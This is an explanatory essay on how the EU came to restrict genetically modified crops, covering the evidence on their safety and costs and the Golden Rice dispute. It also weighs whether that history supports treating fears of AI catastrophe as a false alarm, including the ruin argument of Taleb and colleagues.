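# The campaign against genetically modified crops as an analogy for concern about AI risk

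## How did Europe come to restrict genetically modified crops?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the history of genetically modified (GM) crops, but they draw different lessons from it. Some think a false alarm about a useful technology led Europe to adopt costly rules, and they expect fear of AI to do the same damage. Others think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and want governments to slow or pause it. They find the GM case encouraging because public pressure held back a profitable product that large companies wanted to sell. Still others see a warning that careless companies and weak oversight can turn the public against a worthwhile technology. All three groups draw on events in the European Union (EU) between about 1996 and 2004.

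### The first GM crops

A GM crop is a plant whose genetic material scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by inserting a gene. The wider term, genetically modified organism (GMO), also covers animals and microbes. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) dates modern genetic engineering to 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg joined the DNA of two viruses. Some of the first people to worry about the technology were its inventors. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but held back because he feared that the altered bacterium might spread to people. In 1975 he organised the Asilomar conference, where about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors drew up voluntary safety guidelines.

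Researchers later modified plants, producing an antibiotic-resistant tobacco in 1982. Chinese farmers planted virus-resistant tobacco in 1992, and the American firm Calgene launched a longer-lasting tomato, the Flavr Savr, in 1994, but it never made money. Profitable modified crops, such as soya, maize and cotton, spread from 1996 and mostly carried one of two traits. Herbicide tolerance lets a plant survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. For insect resistance, a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain insects.

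Both traits save farmers money or trouble, but neither gives shoppers a noticeable benefit. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. The Europeans in his surveys accepted risk from GM medicines, which they thought worthwhile, but not from GM food.

### The precautionary principle

By then European law already contained the precautionary principle, which suited arguments like this one. It began in 1970s Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle"), in the drafting of air pollution law, and spread into most environmental treaties. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty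 as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak form of the principle rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify what governments should do.

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulators to restrict an activity until somebody, usually the developer, shows that it is not hazardous. Critics object that nobody can be absolutely certain that something is safe, so the strong form would apply to any activity. Bourguignon (2015) reports in *The precautionary principle*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that most experts do not think the principle by itself requires bans or a reversed burden of proof.

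The EU wrote the precautionary principle into its environmental law with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, without defining it. In May 1998 the EU's Court of Justice, in a ruling on mad cow disease, held that the principle also covered human health. The EU issued guidelines only in 2000, and they are closer to the weak form of the principle. Under them, measures should be proportionate, and regulators should weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their decisions as the science changes. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's summary of the guidelines, authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

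The dates fit badly with the idea that this principle stopped GM crops in Europe. National ministers asked for those guidelines in June 1999, the same month that several of them announced they would block new GM approvals. The EU had also been approving GM products with the principle already in its treaty. The US Trade Representative's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States* (2004) counts more than ten approvals up to October 1998. The principle gave governments respectable legal language for a reluctance that had other causes.

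### From indifference to refusal

Few Europeans paid attention to GM crops before 1996. Campaigners had been building their case since the 1980s, mostly at conferences and in papers, and had some success with politicians. In 1995 the European Parliament voted 240 to 188 against a directive on biotechnology patents that the campaigners opposed, though it passed a modified version two years later.

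Europe then had two years of bad news, most of it unrelated to GM crops. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE) had probably passed from cattle to people. Later that year the first American shipments of GM soya reached Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. In February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly, the cloned sheep. According to Gaskell, the first headlines were triumphant, but the phrase "Hitler's dream" appeared in newspapers a day later, and within three days the coverage had moved from sheep to eugenics and designer babies.

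BSE and Dolly are trigger events, meaning highly publicised events that shift opinion quickly whether or not they show that the technology in question is dangerous. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it is usually said to have made Europeans distrust officials who told them their food was safe.

The BSE explanation is probably right in part, but people rely on it too heavily. In 1996 the British firm Zeneca was selling tomato paste in cans labelled as containing "genetically altered" tomatoes, and through that summer, only months after the BSE announcement, it outsold every competitor. British shoppers were evidently still willing to buy GM food when it was labelled and they had a choice. PABE, a European research project on public perceptions of agricultural biotechnology, included "It's the fault of the BSE crisis" in its list of myths about public opposition. Gaskell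 gives BSE some weight, but thought the crucial grievance was the lack of labels, which took away shoppers' choice.

Organised campaigning also did much to bring about the restrictions. Under the EU procedure, national authorities could object to an application on grounds of risk, or ask for more data, before they gave a decision. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth targeted governments that were already wary (Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg) and supplied their officials with scientific papers and with scientists willing to criticise the applications. One activist later recalled that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy", which made the work easy. According to Mohorčich, by 1998 there were so many requests for risk information that the approval system stopped working.

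Some governments went further and banned products that the EU had already cleared. France had supported biotechnology until 1997, but in 1998 it suspended three GM maize strains. The Court of Justice found in 2000 that France had no right to do so, but by then the French government was pressing for a halt to all commercial approvals. Britain's government also backed away from GM crops, as voters complained that nobody had consulted them.

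Supermarkets moved faster than any government ministry. In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Within about a year virtually every large food retailer in western Europe had done the same. Gaskell argues that they were protecting their competitive position and that safety had little to do with it. After two decades of mergers, a few big chains dominated European food retailing and competed on quality. A chain that kept GM ingredients after its rivals had dropped them had a lot to lose and almost nothing to gain. Retailers could buy non-GM supplies elsewhere, but the seed companies had no other way to reach European shoppers. The refusal therefore spread back through the supply chain, from shops to food processors to grain handlers, and finally to farmers outside the EU who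 stopped planting GM seed because they might not find a buyer.

The withdrawals also made people more afraid. People in British focus groups told Gaskell's team they saw the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

### What the opinion polls measured

Most accounts of this history cite the same figures for the rise in opposition to GM food, which come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

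| Opponents of GM food among the "decided public" | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |
| EU as a whole | 39% | 53% |

The British figure for 1999 is 53%, though it often appears as 51%. Mohorčich's text repeats this error, although the table beside it has 53%. Gaskell's own tabulation also has 53%, and subtraction gives the same figure from the later trend table in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

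The larger problem is the phrase "decided public". The researchers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. They counted as opponents only those who called it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters were those who answered yes to those three, whether or not they also thought it risky. Everyone else was excluded, including anyone who answered "don't know" to even one question, which removed about half the sample. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20% to 24% between 1996 and 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. The big swing in the headline figures therefore came mostly from a shift from support to mixed or missing answers. The change was real, and politicians would have noticed it, but it doesn't show that Europeans as a whole turned against GM food.

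The figures also cannot establish that opinion drove policy. *Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2000) dates the second survey to November 1999, months after supermarkets had cleared GM products from their shelves and governments had declared their blockade. Some people may have been following their shops and ministers. Optimism about biotechnology in general had also been falling since 1991, well before Dolly. The shock does seem to have been uneven across countries. Austria was hostile throughout, Dutch opinion hardly changed, and opposition rose most steeply in Greece and Luxembourg, which both joined the blockade.

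### When the moratorium began and ended

The EU never passed a law against approving GM crops, which is why people call the halt a *de facto* moratorium, and why its dates wander from one account to the next. The official documents allow a fairly exact chronology:

- **October 1998.** Approvals stop. *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology, records no authorisation after this month.
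- **June 1999.** Ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declare that they will suspend new authorisations until the EU adopts rules on labelling and traceability. Six more governments, Germany's among them, call for a "thoroughly precautionary approach" without joining the suspension.
- **August 2003.** The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets up a panel to hear complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina. The panel later finds the moratorium still in force on this date.
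- **2004.** Approvals resume.

The best short answer is that the moratorium ran from October 1998 to 2004. A 1998 start date refers to the practice, and a 1999 date refers to the announcement. Some accounts say it ended in 2002, which is too early. The panel considered events only up to August 2003, and the moratorium lasted some months longer.

The EU told the WTO panel that no moratorium existed. The panel disagreed, in a finding published in September 2006 (WTO 2006). The ruling was much narrower than a verdict against European precaution, though it is sometimes cited as one. The panel found that the EU had breached a procedural duty to complete its approvals "without undue delay". It declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, as a trade-press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale noted.

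### The rules since then

The five governments got the rules they had asked for. Directive 2001/18 set new terms for releasing GMOs into the environment, and two regulations of September 2003 added rules for GM food and feed, including labelling and traceability. Traceability is the duty to keep records of GM material at each step from seed to shop. In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn (2009) interpret the whole moratorium as a political decision to wait until stricter rules were ready.

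Approvals for growing GM crops were still rare. A GM potato called Amflora was approved in 2010, but the EU's General Court annulled the approval three years later. In 2015 the EU largely gave up on getting its members to agree and amended the directive so that each country could ban cultivation on grounds such as land use or farm policy, even if the crop had passed the EU's safety assessment.

American regulators generally judge the finished product by its own properties, however the breeder arrived at it. Since 1990 the EU has looked first at the process, so a plant made with genetic engineering enters a stricter procedure whatever the change does. A cotton plant that resists weevils and a tomato that ripens slowly have little in common technically, but in Europe they became one legal category and, in time, one object of suspicion. American campaigners helped to keep GM potatoes and GM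 wheat off the market, and in 1999 Heinz, Gerber and Frito-Lay dropped GM ingredients for fear of a backlash. But the campaigners never got a rule that slowed down all GM crops at once.

The process rule became harder to apply once breeders could edit a plant's own genes. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer mutation techniques fall under the GMO law, even when the result could have arisen in nature. Three years later the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded in a study that the law was not fit for such plants, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one. On 17 June 2026 the Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques". It covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from a plant that breeders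 could have crossed with the crop.

The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories of NGT plants. Category 1 plants have changes that could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them as conventional plants, though their seed carries a label and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a GMO risk assessment, authorisation and labelling.

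This moves Europe part of the way towards the American approach, but only for edited plants. Crops with genes from species they could not cross with, the kind disputed in the 1990s, stay under the old law, and nothing in the recitals to the European Union's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) suggests that legislators want to change that. At Parliament's request, the regulation also excludes from category 1, however small the edit, plants that are bred to tolerate herbicides or that produce a known insecticide, the two traits of the first GM crops. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but, as the European Commission notes, applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, every edited plant in the EU is still legally a GMO.

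## Were the warnings about GM crops wrong, and what did the restrictions cost?

Opponents of GM crops said that the food would harm people, that the plants would damage the environment, and that farmers would come to depend on a few large companies. The claim about food was almost certainly wrong for the crops that reached the market. The other two claims were more accurate, although the damage often happened in a different way than campaigners had described.

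### Is the food safe to eat?

The broadest review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), for which a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government, examined more than 900 publications. The committee looked at the crops' chemical make-up, feeding experiments on animals, and the health of livestock before and after GM feed became common. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. If the food caused cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies on a large scale, those rates should have diverged after 1996, but the committee saw no such pattern. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones.

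A comparison like this can rule out a large effect but could easily miss a small one. The committee acknowledged that subtle and long-term effects are hard to detect, and it thought many of the animal experiments were poorly designed. But similar doubt applies to new conventional varieties, which breeders can usually sell without a feeding trial. The finding also covers only the crops on the market at the time. A plant that makes a new protein would need its own assessment.

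The European Commission reached the same conclusion in *A Decade of EU-funded GMO Research* (2010), which summarized 25 years of work by more than 500 independent research groups. It found that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred crops. European taxpayers funded these projects, so it is hard to attribute the result to seed-company money.

The best-known evidence of harm is a rat study that Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues at the University of Caen published in 2012, with photographs of rats carrying huge tumours. For two years they gave rats glyphosate-tolerant maize, water containing the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, or both, and reported more tumours and earlier deaths. But they split their 200 rats into 20 groups of ten, with only one control group for each sex. The strain they used, Sprague-Dawley, very often develops tumours in old age whatever the diet,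 so a few extra tumours in a group of ten could easily be chance. Higher doses also didn't consistently do more harm. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, though its editor found no fraud, and another journal republished it in 2014. The EU then funded G-TwYST, a two-year test of the same maize with larger groups of rats, and the researchers found no adverse effects.

Newer evidence seems to point the same way, but a recent statement of it comes from an interested party. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) is an account by ISAAA, a pro-biotechnology organisation, of a seminar it held with an industry association for Philippine judges. One speaker, a former dean of public health, told the judges that data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects.

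The health effects of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, are still disputed. Thousands of Americans have sued over cancers that they blame on Roundup. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court sent a California man's $28 million award back to the lower courts, because it had recently ruled that federal law bars claims over missing warnings, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. That ruling was about labels and did not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. If it does, GM crops will be partly to blame, since herbicide-tolerant varieties greatly increased its use.

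### Weeds, stray genes and seed companies

Resistant weeds are the clearest harm. When farmers spray the same weedkiller every year, the weeds that survive it spread. Goldburg and colleagues warned in *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest* (1990), written for a coalition of environmental and farm groups, that crops that tolerate weedkillers would deepen farmers' dependence on chemicals and lead to resistant weeds. Scientists at Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller glyphosate and the crops that tolerate it, argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. Within about four years, resistant horseweed was growing in soya fields in Delaware. Farmers sprayed more and went back to older weedkillers, and the seed companies brought out crops that tolerate those as well.

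Campaigners were less accurate about how weeds would become resistant. They often talked of "superweeds" that would pick up the resistance gene from the crop's pollen. In most cases, the weeds instead evolved resistance under heavy spraying. The first glyphosate-resistant weed on record, an Australian ryegrass, appeared in 1996 on land with no GM crops.

It is less clear whether farmers now use more herbicide overall. The National Academies found that the amount per hectare sometimes fell when farmers first adopted herbicide-tolerant crops, but that the reductions generally did not last. They also considered weight a poor measure of harm, because some herbicides are far more toxic than others. Farmers who planted Bt crops sprayed less insecticide, and the crops kept working where growers left "refuges", patches of non-Bt plants on which susceptible insects could survive and breed with any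 resistant ones. Some pests evolved resistance where growers did not leave refuges.

Genes from GM crops also reached neighbouring fields and some wild plants, as opponents had said they would. The National Academies knew of no case in which this had damaged the environment, but there were commercial losses. In 2006 inspectors found traces of an unapproved GM rice in American long-grain rice, and European buyers turned the shipments away. The developer, Bayer, agreed in 2011 to pay growers up to $750 million. The growers lost money because their customers refused GM grain, so their losses were partly a cost of the restrictions.

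The warning about corporate power has held up well. Four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. GM crops are only one cause of this concentration. Plant patents and a wave of chemical-industry mergers caused much of it, and the approval rules probably made it worse, because large companies can afford years of safety testing more easily than small breeders can.

### What did farmers gain?

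Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, pooled 147 studies of GM soya, maize and cotton from around the world. Each study used farm surveys or field trials to compare GM with non-GM plants. These are the average differences:

| | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% (not statistically significant) |
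| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% |

Farmers in developing countries gained the most, with yield gains about 14 percentage points higher than in rich ones.

These figures describe the farms that researchers studied, and may not hold for a whole country. Farmers who try a new seed early are often better farmers, so some of their advantage over their neighbours may come from skill rather than the seed. If GM seed had raised yields by a fifth across the United States, the rise should be visible in national statistics, but the National Academies found no significant sign that American maize, cotton or soya yields had begun to rise faster. This doesn't refute the meta-analysis, since a cotton grower in India with a bad bollworm problem may well gain 25% or more, but it makes 22% a poor guess for a maize grower in northern Germany.

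Kovak and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, estimated that wider planting of existing GM crops in Europe would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's farm emissions. Most of that reduction comes from higher European yields, which would reduce the pressure to clear land elsewhere, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the yield figures. European livestock farmers lost less than crop growers because the EU kept importing GM soya for feed.

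### Golden Rice and the 1.4 million life-years

The most serious accusation against the campaigners is that they let children die by blocking Golden Rice. The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. By 1999 Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg had inserted genes that restart production in the grain, turning it yellow. Lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Unlike earlier GM foods, Golden Rice offered an obvious benefit to the person eating it, and its inventors wanted poor farmers to have it without paying for the technology.

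People who quantify the harm usually say that India lost 1.4 million life-years because Golden Rice was delayed. That figure comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), by the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman, and is a total for the ten years from 2002. They started from an earlier estimate that India loses about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) to vitamin A deficiency annually. Under that earlier study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9%. Over ten years, this comes to 2.04 million. Discounting at 3% a year, so that later years count for less, reduces the total to 1,424,680.

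Other writers inflated the number. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops, reported life-years as lives in its 2014 headline, *Golden Rice opposition has cost almost $2B and 1.4 million lives*. With 3% discounting, a small child's death counts for roughly 30 life-years, so 1.4 million life-years implies tens of thousands of deaths. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg noted that about eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency in 12 years, and asked whether opponents of GM food were partly responsible. That figure covers every such death in the world, and if Golden Rice prevents 9% of the damage, most of those children would have died even with it.

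Wesseler and Zilberman also put a price on the opposition, and here their reasoning runs backwards from the delay. A government that cared only about costs and benefits would have approved the rice in 2002. India did not, so its officials must have perceived some further cost, at least as large as this:

G* = (B − C) × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

B − C is the net benefit of the rice, which the two economists put at $2.76 billion. The discount rate, μ, is about 3%. The variable h is the yearly chance that something settles the officials' doubts, set at 0.1 for an expected wait of ten years, and q is the chance that the doubts prove groundless, set at one half. The result is $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year, which they call an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

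The calculation shows how much official doubt it would take to explain the delay, but it assumes that doubt was the cause and does not test this. The count of life-years lost depends on the same assumption, because it starts in 2002 on the premise that farmers could have had the seed by then. If they couldn't, the opposition did not cause India to lose those years.

### Who delayed Golden Rice?

Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argued that Golden Rice wasn't ready, and the breeding record supports them. The first seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in 2001, and breeders there had to cross the new trait into varieties that local farmers grow. Confined field trials were under way by 2008. According to The Ecologist's *Golden rice*, more than 14 years after the work began, the best lines still yielded less than otherwise identical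 plants without the trait. IRRI gave up on the version it had been testing and turned to another, GR2E. Stone pointed out in WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that, as of 2016, nobody had applied to grow the rice commercially in the Philippines, where the work was furthest along. Resource's *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015) blames the lost life-years on the Indian government's refusal to import the rice, but there was no finished crop to import.

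Protesters tore up a test plot of golden rice in the Philippines in August 2013, and Grist's *Golden rice* describes how this intensified the dispute. The damage probably did little to delay the crop, because it was one plot among several and yields were disappointing elsewhere too.

A better case against the campaigners is about the rules they helped bring about. Regulators approve a single insertion of a gene at a single place in the plant's DNA, so breeders have to choose one version early, and a bad choice sets them back years. Regulators also prefer developers to remove the antibiotic-resistance genes used as laboratory markers, which Wesseler and Zilberman call slow work with no safety benefit. Golden rice's inventors brought in Syngenta in 2000 partly because it knew how to prepare approval dossiers. The two economists blamed "misguided regulations" in *Golden Rice* (2016), their reply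 to critics. That seems fairer than blaming protesters, but it is still unclear how much of the delay before 2016 was due to regulation.

After that, it is easier to tell what caused the delay. The developers applied in the Philippines in 2017, got approval for the rice as food in 2019 and received a planting permit in July 2021, the first in any country according to The Star's *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021). They applied in Bangladesh in November 2017, and that application was still under review two years later, according to IRRI's *Philippines approves Golden Rice for direct use as food and feed*. Officials can move faster. Philippine officials issued a permit for a different GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, on 27 April 2026 after an application in October 2025, according to PhilRice (2026), the government's rice institute.

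The campaigners themselves contributed mostly through the courts. Their lawsuit over a GM eggplant led the Philippine Supreme Court to halt all GM field tests in December 2015, though it reversed that decision the next August. In October 2022 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, petitioned against Golden Rice itself. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) objects to that reasoning. The objection is partly justified, because the Rio Declaration's version of the principle applies only where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and the court came close to treating uncertainty itself as that threat.

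The order was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) refers to "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice, which may be a mistaken reference to the Court of Appeals. MASIPAG now wants the government to suspend the iron and zinc rice as well.

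It is hard to say how many children the ban is harming. Stone and Glover doubted that farmers would choose to plant Golden Rice. They also noted in *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* (The Conversation) that the country had already halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. By contrast, GM maize, which seed companies sell for profit, has spread to 741,000 hectares of the Philippines.

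## Does the GM case show that fear of AI is a false alarm?

The false-alarm reading applies this record to AI. People rarely set the argument out in full, but it has four premises:

1. Scientists said GM crops were safe, and shoppers and governments ignored them.
2. The catastrophe that opponents predicted never happened.
3. The rules that governments adopted outlasted the fear and did harm.
4. Fear of AI resembles fear of GM crops in the ways that matter.

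The conclusion is that governments should not restrict AI because of this fear. The first three premises are roughly true, at least for food safety and for Europe, although campaigners against the restrictions often exaggerate the harm. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which people who use the comparison seldom defend.

### Oren Etzioni and the "Frankenfood" campaign

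The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote the fullest recent version, a 2026 article for GeekWire. It isn't about catastrophe. His target is hostility to AI-written text, such as the decision by Wikipedia's volunteer editors to ban language models from generating or rewriting articles. He expects this movement to fade as the campaign against "Frankenfood" did. (Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined that word in a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*.)

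Etzioni gives three reasons why GM crops succeeded. First, shoppers cannot tell GM corn syrup from ordinary corn syrup, and they eventually stop wondering which they are buying. Second, the seeds saved farmers money, so farmers planted them and grocers stocked food made from the crops. Third, voluntary labels gave the worried minority a way to avoid GM food. The Non-GMO Project, an American labelling scheme, has verified more than 50,000 products. He thinks all three reasons apply to AI text, which many readers cannot distinguish from human writing and which costs almost nothing to produce.

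His crop figures are impressive. Herbicide-tolerant varieties rose from 17% of American soya acreage in 1997 to 96% by 2025, and they now cover 92% of maize and 93% of cotton. After federal law made GM labels compulsory in 2022, Cornell researchers found that shoppers hardly changed what they bought. But all these figures are American, and European farmers still grow very few GM crops.

Etzioni concedes that seed companies have merged, farmers overuse herbicides and the Roundup lawsuits continue, but he says the Frankenfood campaign warned of none of this. This claim is hard to reconcile with Goldburg and colleagues' 1990 prediction of resistant weeds and heavier dependence on chemicals, or with two decades of complaints about corporate control of seed.

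His three reasons may well be right about AI text, but they don't apply to concern about AI risk, because they are all about what buyers will accept. A shopper who dislikes GM corn syrup can buy something else, but nobody can opt out of an AI system that a company has lost control of.

### Did Europeans stop worrying?

Etzioni says Eurobarometer recorded a fall in European concern about GM food, from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019. The two figures probably come from different survey questions.

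Concern had not fallen by 2010, when it stood at 66%, according to an article that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted. The European Food Safety Authority then developed a new survey for 2019. It promised only "some useful comparisons" with earlier surveys, in an announcement that the documentation centre CDE Almería reposted. ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019) says interviewers prompted people with a list of 15 topics. The British results sheet in Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2019) covers only respondents who had heard of at least one of those topics.

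The new format seems to have lowered the score for every worry. GM food ranked fourth in 2010 with 66%, so three other worries scored at least that much. In 2019 the most common worry, the misuse of antibiotics, hormones and steroids in farm animals, reached only 44%. A change in the questions seems a much likelier explanation than Europeans becoming less worried about food in general. The ranking is therefore a better guide than the percentage. GM food fell from fourth to eighth, though this comparison is also approximate because the 2019 list included new items such as microplastics.

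Wording also affected survey results within a single year. GMWatch's *GM food is dangerous say majority of Europeans* (2005) reported that 54% of respondents to a different Eurobarometer survey in 2005 agreed that GM food is "dangerous".

Concern about GM food has declined somewhat. When interviewers asked Europeans in 2025 to name their food worries in their own words, only 6% mentioned GMOs or biotechnology, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025). GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, argues in *GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away* that Europeans stopped worrying because manufacturers had taken GM ingredients out of almost all their food. If that is even partly right, the restrictions themselves reduced the worry, as restrictions on lead paint did, and the decline is little evidence of whether the original fear was reasonable.

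### Other failed prophecies

Critics who apply the GM case to AI catastrophe itself mostly do so in passing. Marie Boran opens her column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) with "Grey goo! Frankenfoods! Killer bots!" and predicts that in 30 years somebody will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Her one paragraph on GM crops is about how the word "Frankenfood" spread, and she doesn't compare the evidence of danger in the two cases.

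Others make the same kind of argument without mentioning GM crops. Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) lists failed predictions of nuclear extinction, mass famine and peak oil as grounds for doubting AI fears. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* has a similar list. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues that the case for AI extinction rests on parables and makes no testable predictions.

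Lists like these depend on who compiles them. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies and points to a European Environment Agency report on cases where governments ignored early warnings and people suffered as a result. Bailey's own list includes Bertrand Russell's 1963 view that nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity within the century. It didn't, but few people conclude that nuclear weapons were never dangerous.

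A toy calculation shows how little one false alarm can settle. Suppose a government restricts a technology whenever the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of restricting it. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of restricting | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| AI, as a sceptic sees it | 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | No |
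| AI, as a worried researcher sees it | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | Yes |

The sceptic and the researcher agree about GM crops but disagree about the probability of harm from AI. The GM case is relevant to that probability only as one more false alarm, which should lower it somewhat. Suppose eight earlier alarms had all proved false. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating from a short record, the chance that the next one is true would be 1 in 10. Adding GM crops as a ninth false alarm lowers this to 1 in 11. If the researcher cuts her 1% in the same proportion, the expected loss falls from 100 to about 91, which is still far above 20.

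### The ruin argument

The rule fails if the loss is infinite, and some opponents of GM crops argued that it was. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, start with a gambler who keeps betting all his money. He may win many times, but after one loss he has nothing left to bet. They call this kind of outcome "ruin", which for society means something like human extinction or the end of life across the planet.

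If each trial carries a probability p of ruin, and the trials are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in n trials is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 1,000 trials and more than 99% after 5,000. A risk that looks acceptable once will almost certainly end in disaster if people keep taking it. Taleb and his co-authors add that ruin is permanent, so they treat the harm as infinite. Any chance of ruin above zero then produces an infinite expected loss, which no benefit can outweigh. They would therefore require the developer to show near-certain safety before going ahead.

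They don't apply this to every danger. They exempt nuclear power in modest amounts, because an accident does local damage of a kind engineers have studied. They do apply it to GM crops, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody can then recall the genes, and because almost everyone eats maize in some form. They think conventional breeding is safer, since a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads.

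The 63% figure depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the risk stays the same in every trial. If people learned from experience and the risk halved each time, the total would level off at about 0.2%. Another is that the risks are independent. If the real doubt is whether inserting genes is dangerous in itself, a thousand crops share a single risk, and the total stays at 0.1% however many of them farmers plant. Treating the harm as infinite is an even bigger assumption, because it makes a one-in-a-trillion chance count as much as a one-in-ten chance.

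Steven Novella rejected that last step in NeuroLogica Blog's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He said he would accept a trillion-to-one chance of a black hole swallowing the Earth in exchange for cheap, clean fusion power. But his main objection was that even invasive species, which he considers far riskier than GM crops, don't make ecosystems collapse. They can devastate an ecosystem, but a new balance emerges. He also complained that the argument leaves out the risks of the alternatives, since growing food without GM crops uses land and pesticides too. If planting and not planting each carry some minute chance of ruin, a rule that gives ruin an infinite penalty rates both as infinitely bad and cannot choose between them. Genetic Literacy Project's *Fear of rogue organism, global catastrophe drives anti-GMO hysteria* (2015) excerpts a more sympathetic writer,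 who called the fear of a world-destroying organism rational but said the risk was not unique to genetic engineering.

Taleb and colleagues argue that decades of harmless harvests don't prove GM crops safe, just as surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. They are partly right. If the chance of ruin were 0.1% per trial, there would be a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without ruin, so a clean record alone cannot exclude a risk of that size. The better reason to dismiss the risk for crops is that nobody has described a plausible way for a maize plant with a Bt gene to end civilisation.

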